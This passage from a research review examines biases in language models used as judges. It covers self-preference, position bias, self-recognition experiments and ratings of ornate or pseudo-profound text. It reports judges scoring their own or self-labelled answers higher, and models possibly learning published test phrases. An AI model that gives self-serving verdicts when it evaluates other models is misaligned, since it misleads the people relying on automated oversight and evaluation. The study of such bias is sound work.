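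The correction probably exaggerates the 8B model's dislike of its own answers. A judge with a strong position bias gives a stable verdict only when it sees a large difference between two answers, and even a small dislike of its own answers can turn most of those verdicts against them. One way to allow for this is to assume the differences a judge sees between matched answers follow a normal distribution, and authorship shifts them by a fixed amount. Under these assumptions, the published rates imply a shift of −0.65 standard deviations for Llama 3.1 8B and −0.57 for Llama 3.3 70B, so the two models are about equally biased against their own answers.

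Masking doesn't explain the change between the DeepSeek releases. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave fewer stable verdicts than V3-0324, which should have made its self-preference look smaller, but its measured self-preference was over nine times as high. The same calculation gives a shift of +0.06 standard deviations for the older release and +0.58 for the newer one. Something other than position bias changed, possibly the quality or style of the answers rather than the judging.

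Other researchers have met the same problem. Laurito and colleagues gave the example of a model that takes the first option 80% of the time and otherwise prefers model-written text 90% of the time. If it saw each pair in both orders, it would seem to prefer model-written text only 58% of the time. In the data that Żatuchin reanalysed, Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions 19.5 percentage points less often than other models'. But order decided 72% of the choices involving its own text and only 26% of the others. Among choices that didn't depend on order, it chose its own text 1.9 points more often. The correction above assumes that order matters equally for a judge's own answers and for others', which wasn't true for Llama here.

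A similar effect appears in judges' preference for models from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, judges from four open families compared answers by models from those families but never judged their own answers. An answer got 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge in its own family than from the other judges. On pairs with a stable verdict, the difference was 21.1 points, but this isn't a clean correction because judges contributed very different numbers of stable pairs. Smaller judges showed less family preference than larger ones (4.6 against 6.7 points), as masking would predict, but a second run of the smaller judges at higher numerical precision gave 6.6 points.

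### Conflicting figures and one-letter verdicts

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* reports some contradictory results. For text generation, one table lists Qwen3-235B-Thinking's self-preference as 0.86 and another lists it as 0.336. Gemma 3 27B's is −0.12 in the first table and +0.117 in the second. Qwen3-235B-Thinking's overall figure is only 0.124, although both tables list 0.336 or higher for each of the three main types of task. Those types cover 86 of the 100 questions, and the other 14 could not plausibly lower the average that much. The figures by task are too unreliable to show on which tasks self-preference is strongest.

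The results for reasoning models are also doubtful. When two answers differed by at least 2.5 points, DeepSeek-R1 picked the better one 55% of the time and Kimi-K2-Thinking 51%, close to chance. Yet DeepSeek-R1 was right on 83% of the unedited pairs in JudgeBiasBench. The prompt in the 2.5-point test allowed only a single letter as output, which may have stopped these models from reasoning or led to verdicts that the software misread. GLM-4.5-Air scored 52%, but its baseline implies that it gave stable verdicts on 83% of closely matched pairs. A judge that consistent is unlikely to be guessing when the answers clearly differ, so one of the two figures is probably wrong.

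Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce self-preference by asking judges to compare the answers on five separate qualities before choosing. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average in four judges that strongly favoured their own answers, and by 69.9% in LongCat. But measured self-preference also falls when a judge changes its verdict more often. The share of stable verdicts under the new prompt would show whether the judges had become fairer or only less consistent.

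### Judges that prefer other models' answers

Negative self-preference is harder to dismiss as an artefact of the method in Claude Sonnet 4.5 than in the Llama models. Under the simple model, position bias can't make the measure negative, only pull it towards zero. Errors in matching should have pushed the measure up, since Claude's answers scored well overall. Yang and colleagues suggest that Claude overcorrects for a bias towards itself, but they didn't test this. The baseline doesn't remove preferences for style, so Claude may instead prefer a style of answer that it doesn't usually write.

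In the tests by Pombal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more lenient with its own failing code than with other models', so it does not disfavour its own output on every task.

Differences in quality can also make a judge appear to favour or disfavour its own answers. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200. All ten then rated the sets from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had chosen them. Since the list supplied all the wording, no model could favour its own prose. Kimi K2.6 rated its own sets 1.09 points higher than the others, and Qwen3.6-35B rated its own 0.90 points lower. But nearly every judge rated Kimi's sets highly, so quality explains at least part of Kimi's preference.

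The researchers then adjusted for the quality of each model's sets and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost every set one of two neighbouring scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, with a small negative effect on originality (−0.13). A separate analysis with all ten judges also found no significant average effect, but individual judges varied widely around it, so an average near zero doesn't mean that every judge is fair.

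### Subtracting the verdicts of other judges

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared each judge with a panel of three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). Their score is how often the judge prefers its own answers minus how often the panel prefers those same answers. If a judge prefers its own answer on 60% of pairs and the panel prefers that answer on 50%, the score is +10 points. Tastes that the judge shares with the panel cancel out, which is an advantage over the baseline used by Yang and colleagues.

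This approach also deals better with position bias. The researchers read off the probability that the judge gave to each answer, averaged it over both orders, and took the answer with the higher average as the winner. Suppose position adds a fixed push β to the log-odds, as in the model behind *BayesJudge*. If θ is the judge's log-odds for its own answer without that push, the average probability is

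½[σ(θ + β) + σ(θ − β)]

where σ converts log-odds to a probability. This is above one half exactly when θ is positive, whatever the size of β. The judge's preference therefore decides the winner even when its likelier choice would flip with the order.

On AlpacaEval, self-preference fell as models got larger. It was +41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and +2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B when each compared its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B. For the Llama-3.1 models without chat training, it was +21.6 at 8B and +0.4 at 70B. Chen and colleagues conclude that developers should use larger models as judges.

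But this score treats poor judgement as self-preference when a weak model is the judge. A judge that tossed a coin would choose its own answers 50% of the time. If the panel chose them on a share g of pairs, its score would be

50% − g

In a check against human verdicts, the panel chose Llama-3.1-8B's answers over Llama-3.1-70B's on 34% of 100 pairs. An 8B judge that guessed would choose its own answers about 50% of the time, and so would score +16 points without favouring them. The 0.5B Qwen model's answers were presumably much worse than those of its 70B opponent, so guessing could produce most of its +41.7. The fall in scores as models get larger is therefore good evidence that larger models judge more accurately, but weak evidence that they favour their own answers less.

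A weak judge that mostly follows position thus scores near zero on Yang and colleagues' measure, while a weak judge that guesses scores far above zero on the measure discussed here. The two measures could show opposite trends even if judges of every size preferred their own answers equally.

Differences between versions of a model are ambiguous in the same way. In one comparison, Llama-3.1-8B scored +25.6 points before chat training and +0.2 after. Chat training improves both a model's answers and its ability to follow a judging prompt, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model became less biased toward its own text.

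The differences were small among stronger judges, where guessing matters less. Three 32-billion-parameter models built on the same base scored +2.6 (Qwen2.5-32B), +4.8 (a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning) and +0.6 (QwQ-32B, also a reasoning model). Reasoning didn't consistently raise or lower self-preference. Each score comes from 500 pairs, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

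The researchers left stronger models such as GPT-4o out of the panel because of their cost, and the panel agreed with human annotators on only 74 of the 100 pairs in the check. A judge that is better than the panel could be right when it rates its own answer more highly.

The researchers couldn't read the probabilities of closed models, so the result depended on how they counted flips. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose its own answer in both orders on 51.8% of pairs, chose its opponent's in both orders on 1.8%, and flipped on the remaining 46.4%. The panel preferred Haiku's answers 88.0% of the time. Counting each flip as half a win gives Haiku's answers a win rate of 75.0%, which suggests a bias against itself, while leaving flips out gives 96.6%, which suggests a bias in its own favour. Neither figure is a reliable estimate, because stable verdicts tend to come from pairs with a clear difference in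 quality.

### Eight judges ranking the same medical answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) is the widest test of recent judges. Eight models answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written which. The paper measures self-preference by taking the average rank an answer got from the other seven models and subtracting the rank it got from the model that wrote it. If the others rank an answer fourth on average and its author ranks it second, the self-preference is two places.

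All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The order of the answers didn't explain this. The table shows the two models from each developer, with the more capable one first. The average ranks each model received from other judges and from itself are calculated from the published overall ranks and self-preference figures.

| Judge | Average rank from the other judges | Average rank from itself | Self-preference (places) |
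|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

The more capable model showed stronger self-preference in three of the four families, but four comparisons are too few to establish a trend. The developer mattered more than the tier, since both GPT judges favoured their own answers far more than any other judge favoured its own.

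The scale also makes the judges hard to compare. The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so its self-preference could hardly exceed one place, and it came close to that maximum. This may be bias, or Opus may have recognised the best answer more reliably than the other judges. A Qwen judge, whose answers ranked near the bottom, would tend to place them too high if it made random errors. Neither explanation works well for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other judges ranked its answers near the middle, where random errors should largely cancel out, but Sol ranked them close to first. This is the clearest case of self-preference in the study, though a judge with unusual medical standards could both write and prefer the same kind of answer.

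GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers above 93.7% of competing answers, yet scored them 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, probably because it was strict with every answer. Comparing raw scores would wrongly suggest that it disfavoured itself.

The result held under other conditions. Self-preference was 1.26 places when the prompt no longer listed the criteria for a good answer, and 0.53 to 0.62 places when the judges ranked 200 simulated consultations with patients. It was slightly weaker when the judges could see who had written each answer. Physicians had not yet ranked the answers, so some judges may have been right to rank their own higher.

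## Whether judges favour their own text because they recognise it

A judge can favour its own answers without recognising them as its own, for example because it rates its own writing style highly. It would be more worrying if judges favour their own text because they recognise it. In that case, self-preference should grow with capability if stronger models are better at self-recognition (telling their own text from text by others).

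Experiments with authorship labels give good evidence that a judge scores text higher when it believes the text is its own. The evidence that stronger judges are better at recognising their own text when it is unlabelled is much weaker, because models tend to claim as their own whichever answer they think is best.

### Training judges to recognise text

The claim goes back to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. They then showed each model its own summary beside one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, they asked the model which summary it had written and which it preferred. The score is the average probability that the model gave to its own summary across both orderings of the pair, so 0.5 is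 chance.

| Judge | XSUM: recognition / preference | CNN/DailyMail: recognition / preference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.67 / 0.71 | 0.75 / 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 / 0.58 | 0.48 / 0.43 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.51 / 0.51 |
| *GPT-3.5 after fine-tuning* | | |
| To recognise its XSUM summaries | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.74 / 0.75 |
| To recognise its CNN/DailyMail summaries | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.96 / 0.97 |
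| To pick the longer CNN/DailyMail summary | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.17 / 0.19 |

Before fine-tuning, only GPT-4 was clearly better than chance at recognising its own summaries. After fine-tuning on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 recognised nearly all of its summaries and preferred them about as often as it recognised them. The paper's introduction says that Llama 2 also passed 90%, but in the full results, every version of Llama 2 trained to recognise its own summaries scored 0.80 or lower.

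Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned 16 versions of GPT-3.5, some on recognising their own text and others on unrelated tasks such as counting vowels. A version's score for recognising its own text rises almost linearly with its score for preferring that text, and the two scores never differ by more than 0.10. The researchers also ruled out the possibility that training had improved the model's summaries, since judges slightly preferred the ones it wrote before training. They call their results initial evidence, not proof, that recognition causes preference.

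The last row of the table suggests a different reason for the straight line. After GPT-3.5 had learned to pick the longer summary, it rarely claimed or preferred its own CNN/DailyMail summaries. The prompts were nearly identical, so it had probably learned a rule for choosing between two summaries and applied it to every question. Training on recognition could have had the same side effect. Preference would then rise and fall with recognition even if the judge's belief about authorship played no role.

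GPT-4's original results also show preference without recognition. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4 preferred its own summary in both orders on 87.7% of pairs but identified it as its own in both orders on only 59.5%. So on at least 28% of pairs, it consistently preferred a summary that it did not consistently recognise.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, ran a better causal test. They trained three models to recognise their own text, then had them rank answers from several models on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. After training on pairs of chat answers, GPT-oss 20B ranked its own answers an average of 0.76 places higher than before, and Qwen3-30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower than before in five of seven training conditions.

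They also trained GPT-oss 20B to claim Qwen3-30B's text as its own, and it then ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. The model had practised choosing between two answers, which is a different task from ranking, so a narrow habit is a less likely explanation here. But the training may still have taught it to pick out and favour Qwen's style, regardless of who it took to be the author. A useful control would be to train a judge to choose Qwen's text in response to a question that doesn't mention who wrote it.

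Judges may not have favoured their own news summaries much. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the task with their control, which replaces a judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer. GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries 47% to 49% of the time, but chose the replacements 18 to 23 percentage points more often. It may have chosen them more often because they were better, since they came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. That explanation is less likely for GPT-3.5, which showed a similar gap even though its replacements came from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

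### Does recognition grow with capability?

Two studies of ten models each found no consistent self-recognition. The first, *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024), had models write "security questions" meant to reveal which model had written an answer. The models then tried to pick out their own answers from two, three or five candidates. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only 30% of the time. A model that was merely bad at recognition would score about 50%, so GPT-3.5's much lower score suggests that it was picking the better answer. The pattern was much the same when the models were asked which answer they preferred.

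The second study, *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), included newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Given a text and a list of ten possible authors, the models named the right one 10% to 11% of the time, when random guessing would give 10%. At least 94% of their answers named GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts.

This test may understate how well the models recognise their own text, because a model could recognise its text and still not name itself as the author. In one case GPT-5 ruled itself out, reasoning that GPT-5 had not been released yet. In another it leaned towards denying authorship because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea".

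St. Amand and colleagues ran the largest test, with 21 models released up to 2025, three of which they tested both with and without reasoning. The models answered 250 prompts, including requests for summaries, conversation and code. When the models chose between two texts, recognition of their own text correlated with capability, measured by Chatbot Arena rating, at 0.58 to 0.80 depending on the type of task. The correlation was 0.29 to 0.65 when they judged one text at a time.

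However, a model with no self-recognition could produce the same trend by always claiming the better answer as its own. A strong model that wrote the better answer in 80% of pairs would then score 80% on self-recognition, while a weak model that did so in 20% of pairs would score 20%. The models did behave somewhat like this, scoring close to 100% against much weaker models and below 50% against stronger ones.

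To separate recognition from quality, the researchers fitted the line

accuracy = α + β × (the model's rating − the other author's rating)

with a separate α for each model and task type. Averaged over the task types, α is a model's expected accuracy against an author with the same rating. The average across models was 0.60 for pairs and 0.54 for single texts, so most models showed some recognition beyond a preference for quality.

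But this adjusted recognition hardly grows with capability. For pairs, it was 0.54 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the highest rating, and 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B, which had the lowest. The highest score was 0.78, for Qwen3-80B. Across the 23 rated versions, the correlation between rating and adjusted recognition, calculated from the published figures, is 0.13 for pairs and −0.10 for single texts. Ratings are only a rough guide to quality on these prompts, so a modest trend could still exist. But most of the apparent growth in recognition probably comes from stronger models writing better answers.

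### Disguising the author

If judges favour their own text because they recognise it, disguising the text should make them fairer. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek-V3, each chose an option and gave a short reason. They then judged pairs of answers, one right and one wrong.

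When the judge's answer was wrong, claiming it as its own correlated with preferring it (r = 0.63). Both recognition and harmful self-preference fell when another model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, and recognition fell most in the stronger models. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and edited answers. Editing other models' answers in the same way changed the judges' verdicts much less.

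This is fairly good evidence that wording contributes to self-preference, but recognition may not be the reason. Mahbub and Feng repeated the test with four more judges:

| Judge | Recognised its own answer, before → after | Chose the right answer when its own was wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.3% → 7.1% | 26.8% → 33.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.0% → 65.9% | 28.8% → 32.2% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 76.2% → 72.9% | 28.3% → 31.4% |
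| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2% → 42.8% | 60.6% → 63.9% |

Mistral-Small rarely identified its own answers, yet it chose its own wrong answer over a right one 73% of the time. It also improved the most after the edit, although its recognition barely changed. At least for this judge, recognition can't be the main cause of the bias. Replacing words with synonyms also makes a text less predictable to the model that wrote it, which could make the judge favour the text less even if it doesn't recognise the text as its own.

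Mahbub and Feng next tried to remove all differences in style by having the judge rewrite the rival model's answer in its own words, but recognition and harmful self-preference both rose. The researchers conclude that once the styles matched, judges chose the answer they agreed with.

Agreement with an answer's content could also explain much of the original correlation. A judge that wrongly picks option B as correct will prefer the answer that chose B. If asked which answer it wrote, it can infer that it probably wrote that one, so its two verdicts will match even if it can't recognise its own style.

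In another test, the researchers swapped the reasons so that the judge's own reason supported the rival's correct option. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option, which the researchers attribute to the judges recognising their own writing. But stronger models probably also write more convincing reasons, which would also influence a judge that couldn't recognise its own writing.

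Roytburg and colleagues also applied their control to this task. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B chose their own wrong answers 7 to 8 percentage points less often than other models' wrong answers, while Llama 4 Scout chose its own 6.5 points more often. DeepSeek-V3, the strongest of the original five judges, was not in this test.

### Familiar text, shared taste and similar models

The main rival explanation is that judges favour text they find predictable. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity:

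perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token of the text, given the tokens before it. Low perplexity means that the text is predictable. A model tends to write words that it considers probable, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it. As Żatuchin summarises the 2024 paper *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, judges scored low-perplexity text higher regardless of who had written it. Self-preference would then be one case of a general preference for familiar text.

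This effect could grow as models get larger. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured models' uncertainty about the next token (entropy) as they read different texts. Models with about 2 billion parameters were no more certain when reading their own text than other models' text. At about 70 billion parameters, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on their own text, equivalent to 10% to 33% fewer plausible next tokens. The experiment didn't involve judging, so it shows that larger models find their own text more familiar, but not that they score it higher for that reason.

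A second possibility is that models favour model-written text in general, not just their own. In the data that Żatuchin reanalysed, models favoured their own text over human text hardly more than they favoured other models' text over human text. The difference was 1.3 percentage points for product descriptions, −1.0 for paper abstracts and 5.4 for film summaries. Each of the five models wrote all three kinds of text, making 15 sets. The model that wrote a set was also the judge that favoured it most in only four of the 15, and chance alone would give three. The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points across all three kinds of text, so a large preference for their own text over other models' text is unlikely in these models, though a small one is possible.

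Judges may also favour models that resemble them, including models that make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) links this similarity to greater capability. Hossain and colleagues similarly found that strong judges share more of their errors. A strong judge might therefore accept another strong model's mistake as readily as its own.

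But similarity doesn't explain all of the self-preference on questions with known answers. Several large judges still preferred their own version when another model had reached the same wrong answer. Roytburg and colleagues also excluded models in the judge's own family from their control. If judges favoured those models nearly as much as themselves, this should have made self-preference look larger, but the results barely changed.

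### The effect of a label

Telling a judge who wrote each text tests whether its belief about authorship affects its verdict. Panickssery and colleagues added correct or swapped labels to the summaries. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries fell from 0.73 with correct labels to 0.32 with swapped ones, so it mostly followed the label. On CNN/DailyMail, the preference fell only from 0.94 to 0.89. Labels therefore seem to matter less when the judge already has a strong preference.

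*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* provides a cleaner test because it uses sets of story elements, which contain no prose for a judge to recognise. The ten judges included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. For each judge, the researchers put together 40 pairs of sets, matched by the scores the judge had given them without labels. They then labelled each set as either the judge's own selection or another language model's.

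| Average score out of 7 | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Set chosen by the judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Set chosen by another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the average score by about 0.4 points, while the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own. This is strong evidence that a judge can score a text higher because it believes the text is its own.

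Without labels, these judges had shown no self-preference on average, although a simple classifier could identify the model from its choices 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The choices therefore contained the information needed for recognition, but the judges either didn't detect it or didn't act on it. The lack of self-preference also fits the familiarity explanation, since the list gave every model the same wording.

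Labelling answers with real model names may have a different effect from labelling them "self" or "other". In Ansari and colleagues' study of medical answers, self-preference was slightly weaker when the judges were shown who had written each answer. Judges may also associate a model's name with its reputation, which could offset the effect of identifying an answer as the judge's own.

### Predictions for a still stronger judge

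The explanations can all be partly true, but they make different predictions about stronger judges.

| Cause of self-preference | Prediction for a stronger judge | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Favours its own text more if it recognises it better | Recognition barely rises with capability after adjusting for quality |
| Familiar text | Favours its own text more, and equally predictable text by others just as much | Larger models find their own text more predictable, but the effect on verdicts by size is untested |
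| Shared taste | Favours the same model-written text as other judges do | Holds for five models from 2024 or earlier, with no test by capability |
| Similarity | Favours other strong models too, especially when they share its mistakes | Strong judges share more errors, but several large judges still prefer their own version of a shared error |
| Labels | No clear change with capability, and no effect when authorship is hidden | All ten judges in a 2026 study followed labels, with no comparison by capability |

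Recognition and familiarity are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because both predict that a judge will favour text that resembles its own. A direct test would use judges of several sizes from one family and pair each judge's answers with equally good answers that it finds equally predictable. If larger judges still favoured their own answers more than smaller judges did, familiarity could not be the reason. Researchers could then falsely label each judge's answers as another model's. If that removed the preference, the judge's belief about who wrote the answers would be the likelier cause, although a strong enough label would override the preference whatever its cause.

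## Answers that sound sophisticated

A judge that favours familiar wording may also favour wording typical of educated writers, such as rare words, long sentences, technical terms and literary images. This bias could grow with capability, because a model has to read fairly well to notice that a text sounds sophisticated. Several studies have found signs that judges overrate such text. None shows that stronger judges overrate it more, and the earliest suggests that they overrate it less.

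### Separating style from substance

Ornate writing tends to be long, and writers who use technical terms often have more to say. To isolate the effect of style, a test has to keep length fixed and vary wording and content separately. The simplest design uses four versions of each text. Here are invented scores from one judge:

| Score out of 10 | Text makes sense | Text makes no sense |
|---|---|---|
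| Plain wording | 5 | 2 |
| Ornate wording | 8 | 7 |

Ornate wording adds 3 points to the text that makes sense and 5 to the text that doesn't, or 4 on average. Making sense adds 3 points to the plain text and 1 to the ornate text, or 2 on average. Style therefore affects this judge's scores twice as much as sense does. The ratio allows comparisons between judges that use different score ranges. If stronger judges favor style more, the ratio should rise with capability.

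An AI judge may be right to score ornate wording above plain wording when it is rating literary quality, but not when it is checking whether a proof is correct. If the text is nonsense, a higher score for ornate wording is much more clearly a mistake, because the text has no depth to reward.

### Pseudo-profound sentences in 2023

*Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and five open models on sentences that sound deep but mean little, such as "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us." The models rated 30 of these sentences, ten mundane ones and ten motivational ones on a scale from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). The paper compared the models' ratings with those of 198 people who rated the same sentences in a 2015 study by the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues.

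People gave the pseudo-profound sentences an average rating of 2.56, below the scale's midpoint of 3, while the reported average for the models was 3.70. The model Tk-Instruct was an exception, but it also underrated the motivational sentences, so it probably just gives low ratings in general.

GPT-4 was by far the most capable of the six models, and it overrated all three kinds of sentence by similar amounts. Vicuna-13B, Flan-T5 XL and two versions of Llama 2 13B overrated the pseudo-profound sentences most, or overrated only those. The trade hypothesis predicts the reverse. The evidence is thin, though, because a test with ten mundane and ten motivational sentences could easily miss a modest difference. People also rated the motivational sentences highest, which left GPT-4 less room to overrate them.

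Training affected the ratings even when model size stayed the same. The version of Llama 2 13B trained with human feedback rated every kind of sentence as more profound than the version without that training did. Human feedback usually makes a model a more capable assistant, so comparing chat models with untuned ones could show a rise in this bias that isn't caused by better reading.

When the prompt included one or three pseudo-profound sentences and explained that they were meaningless, GPT-4's ratings of other pseudo-profound sentences fell to about the human level. Its ratings of mundane and motivational sentences did not change significantly. GPT-4 could evidently tell that the pseudo-profound sentences were empty, but it did not mark them down for it until it was given that standard.

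Prompts that asked for step-by-step thinking made no such difference. But this is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the researchers had each model produce only a single token, the rating, so the models couldn't write out any steps.

Pennycook's study also gives a reason to doubt that the bias grows with capability. People with higher verbal intelligence and a habit of deliberate thinking were better at detecting pseudo-profound sentences. If language models followed the same pattern, more capable judges would be less likely to rate such sentences highly.

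### Literary nonsense from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, ran a similar test on much newer models. The news agency AFP described the test in *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, published in The Star in March 2026. Heilig began with three short sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then rewrote them in increasingly far-fetched ways, using words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. The most extreme versions were close to nonsense, and one included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum".

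Heilig had OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, rate each version out of 10 for literary quality, and repeated the tests many times. The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning switched on. This is better evidence about reasoning than the 2023 study, since these models could work through the text before rating it. Length can't explain much of the effect, since the extreme example that AFP printed has 17 words and the original text has 14.

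Heilig's comparison runs diagonally across the table of invented scores, from plain sense (5) to ornate nonsense (7). The difference of 2 points is what ornament adds to nonsense minus what sense adds to plain text:

7 − 5 = (7 − 2) − (5 − 2) = 5 − 3

Nonsense can win only if the judge rewards ornament more than it penalizes a failure to make sense. This is a demanding test, so the models' failure is fairly strong evidence that style can outweigh sense. But the difference could grow from one version to the next either because the newer model rewards ornament more or because it gives less weight to whether a plain text makes sense.

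AFP reported the effect in both GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, so it persisted from August 2025 to March 2026. But the report gives no scores for individual versions and mentions no model older than GPT-5, so the bias could be rising slowly, falling slowly or unrelated to capability.

Asking for a literary rating may also have encouraged the error. Three flat sentences about a man in the rain have little literary merit, and a judge could reasonably take a dense string of images for experimental poetry. The error is harder to excuse in Heilig's other test, where adding nonsense to an argument could raise or lower GPT's evaluation of it. Since the effect went both ways, the nonsense seems to have worked partly as a distraction and not only as a sign of quality.

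Testing later versions is difficult because models can learn the test phrases. Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025 and afterwards noticed GPT calling some of the phrases a "literary experiment". This suggested to him that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. His examples could also have entered the training data accidentally, or the model may just have found a fair description for strange text. If the model was modified or trained on the examples, a newer version could give the old phrases lower scores while still overrating new nonsense of the same kind. A comparison between versions would therefore need new phrases each time.

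Henry Shevlin, who studies AI at the University of Cambridge and wasn't involved in Heilig's work, told AFP that he wasn't sure people were very different. AFP mentioned no human ratings of Heilig's texts, so these tests can't show whether Shevlin is right. The 2023 study partly supports him, since people also rated pseudo-profound sentences above mundane ones. But people were clearly less impressed than the models, whose average rating was more than a point higher on a five-point scale.

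A weakness that people share can still do more damage in an automated judge, because training pushes other models towards whatever that judge rewards. Heilig warned that models which judge each other's work could pass the effect on to later versions, and said he had seen this in his tests. Shevlin said the weakness could be abused wherever people supervise the judging only lightly, for example at academic journals that use language models to review submissions.

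### Complex abstracts and research quality

Research evaluation is a realistic test because complex language in research articles is neither nonsense nor obviously out of place. In *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) analysed 99,277 articles that British universities had submitted to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment. ChatGPT scored each article from its title and abstract, using the REF's instructions for human reviewers. The researchers then checked whether articles with harder-to-read abstracts got higher scores.

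Their main measure of difficulty was the Flesch–Kincaid grade, an estimate of the years of American schooling that a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Adding five words to the average sentence raises the grade by about 2, and so does adding one syllable to every sixth word.

The REF destroyed its scores for individual articles, so Kousha and Thelwall could not compare the grades directly with its experts' scores. They used two substitutes. For 500 articles in each of six subjects, Thelwall had estimated the REF score himself. For the full collection, they gave each article the average score of the department that submitted it. The table shows how strongly each kind of score correlated with the grade.

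| Correlation with reading difficulty | ChatGPT, 500 articles | Thelwall's estimates, same articles | ChatGPT, full collection | Department averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical Medicine | 0.329 | 0.124 | 0.353 | 0.069 |
| Public Health | 0.218 | 0.037 | 0.185 | 0.003 |
| Allied Health Professions | 0.291 | 0.072 | 0.285 | 0.071 |
| Psychology | 0.294 | 0.137 | 0.244 | 0.057 |
| Biological Sciences | 0.058 | 0.019 | 0.113 | 0.013 |
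| Agriculture | 0.342 | 0.168 | 0.322 | 0.177 |

In all six subjects, ChatGPT's scores correlated more strongly with difficulty than the human scores did, but the correlation was still modest. For the clinical articles it was 0.329, which means that difficulty accounts for about 11% of the variation in ChatGPT's ranking, compared with 1.5% for Thelwall's estimates.

Length did not explain the preference for complexity. In Clinical Medicine, ChatGPT's scores rose with difficulty but fell with the length of the abstract (a correlation of −0.311). In History and Philosophy, longer abstracts scored higher.

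Part of the gap between ChatGPT and the human scores could be noise. ChatGPT's scores were averages over three models and repeated requests, which removes random variation, while Thelwall's were one person's estimates. Noise in a score shrinks its correlations by a factor of √R, where R is the share of the score's variation that isn't noise. For noise alone to turn 0.329 into 0.124, R would have to be

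(0.124 / 0.329)² ≈ 0.14

so 86% of the variation in Thelwall's scores would have to be random. In Public Health the figure would be 97%. Estimates that poor would be almost useless, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Department averages are cruder because they give a department's best and worst articles the same score, but that noise can only weaken a correlation, not reverse it. Across the 34 subjects, ChatGPT's scores rose significantly with difficulty in 23 and fell in one. The department averages rose in nine and fell in six, including Philosophy and English Language and Literature. So in some humanities subjects, the departments that the experts rated highly tended to write plainer abstracts.

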